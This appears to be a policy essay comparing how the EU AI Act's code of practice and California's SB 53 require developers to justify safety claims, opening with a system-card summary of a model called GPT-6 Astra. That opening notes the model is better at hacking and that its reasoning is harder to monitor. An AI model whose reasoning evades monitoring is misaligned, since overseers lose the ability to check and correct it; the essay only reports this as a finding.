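> On deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, GPT-6 Astra followed OpenAI's safety policies more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built many of its tests around cases that existing models had handled badly, so the results do not show how often either model fails in ordinary use. Astra is also better at hacking, and its reasoning is harder to monitor.

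Six days after the release, OpenAI added a similar caution to the alignment part of the system card: a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable across settings. The shorter overview calls Astra "better aligned" without that caution. People are more likely to read the overview, so it should state the limits too.

### What Europe and California require

Developers of general-purpose AI can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its voluntary code of practice or in some other way. The European Commission's powers to enforce these rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The non-profit institute also hosts the code's text on the most advanced models, titled *Safety & Security Chapter*. California's SB 53 is a law, and AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies,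 has the enacted text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Weapons such as biological ones, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, plus other large-scale risks the developer identifies | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds |
| What the developer must explain | In detail, why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | Its risk assessments and their results, in summary (large developers only) |
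| When the reasoning stops holding | The developer must list foreseeable conditions | No matching duty for each model |
| Who sees the explanation | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The public, apart from permitted redactions |
| Updates | When something seriously weakens the justification, and usually every six months for a company's most capable models | With each new or substantially modified model |

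The European code comes much closer to requiring a complete claim. Developers must consider availability when they identify risks, and the code's list of possible sources of risk includes how a company releases the model, how many people use it, how easily someone could remove the safeguards, and how many people might want to misuse it. But the risk levels that developers set to decide whether to go ahead must be based on what the model can do, while considering other factors is optional. A company could therefore discuss its number of users at length and still base its decision mainly on capability.

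SB 53 leaves out most harm that builds up from many small cases. If AI-assisted fraudsters took $2,000 from each of a million people in separate scams, the loss would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. The definition also seems to exclude hacking that a person directs, because it covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

California's law is stricter about information that is already available. A developer may disregard the risk from such information only if people can get it in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, such as a textbook. A rival's chatbot doesn't count, so this part of the baseline doesn't change each time a competitor releases a model.

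The European code makes more allowance for rivals' models in its rules on protecting weights from theft, which a developer doesn't have to follow if its model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. The code also lets developers skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code came out or have gone through a full assessment. The developer must also know it in detail, so it will usually be one of the developer's own models. These conditions make it harder to string together many comparisons in which each model is only slightly riskier than the last.

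SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This should discourage outright lies, but it may do little about "our model is safe", which is too vague to disprove easily. A cautious lawyer might even prefer it to a precise claim for that reason. Requiring developers to give detailed reasons, as Europe does, is a better remedy, but the public may see only a summary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that outsiders have little basis for judging whether developers' practices are adequate without more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight.

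### Who can answer for harm in society?

Developers can object that a claim about harm in society makes them responsible for things they don't control. An AI company doesn't run the banks or the police, and it can't stop a competitor from publishing weights. Fraud could rise next year for reasons unrelated to its model. A careful company might then look worse than a careless one only because it released its model at a bad time.

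This is a good reason not to make developers guarantee the level of harm in society. But it doesn't justify an unqualified claim that a model is safe, because a company that can't support a claim about total harm can still make a narrower one about its tests or its service.

Developers also control more than the objection implies. They decide who gets access, what it costs, and whether and when to publish the weights. A company with a closed service knows how many people use it and how many accounts it has suspended for abuse, which outsiders can't learn unless the company tells them. It could also publish a conditional forecast, for instance that it expects no rise in a certain kind of attack as long as no comparable model is available to download. If a rival then releases one, the forecast no longer applies, and the company isn't at fault for having made it.

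Some developers will know very little about the harm their models cause. A company that publishes weights can count downloads but can't see what people do with their copies, and a small company can't survey criminals. Estimating total harm requires figures from many companies, and from hospitals, banks and the police, so a public body is better placed to do it. The EU's AI Office already has some of the information it would need, because developers that follow the code must send it their reports. It can also compare risks across companies, which no single developer can do.
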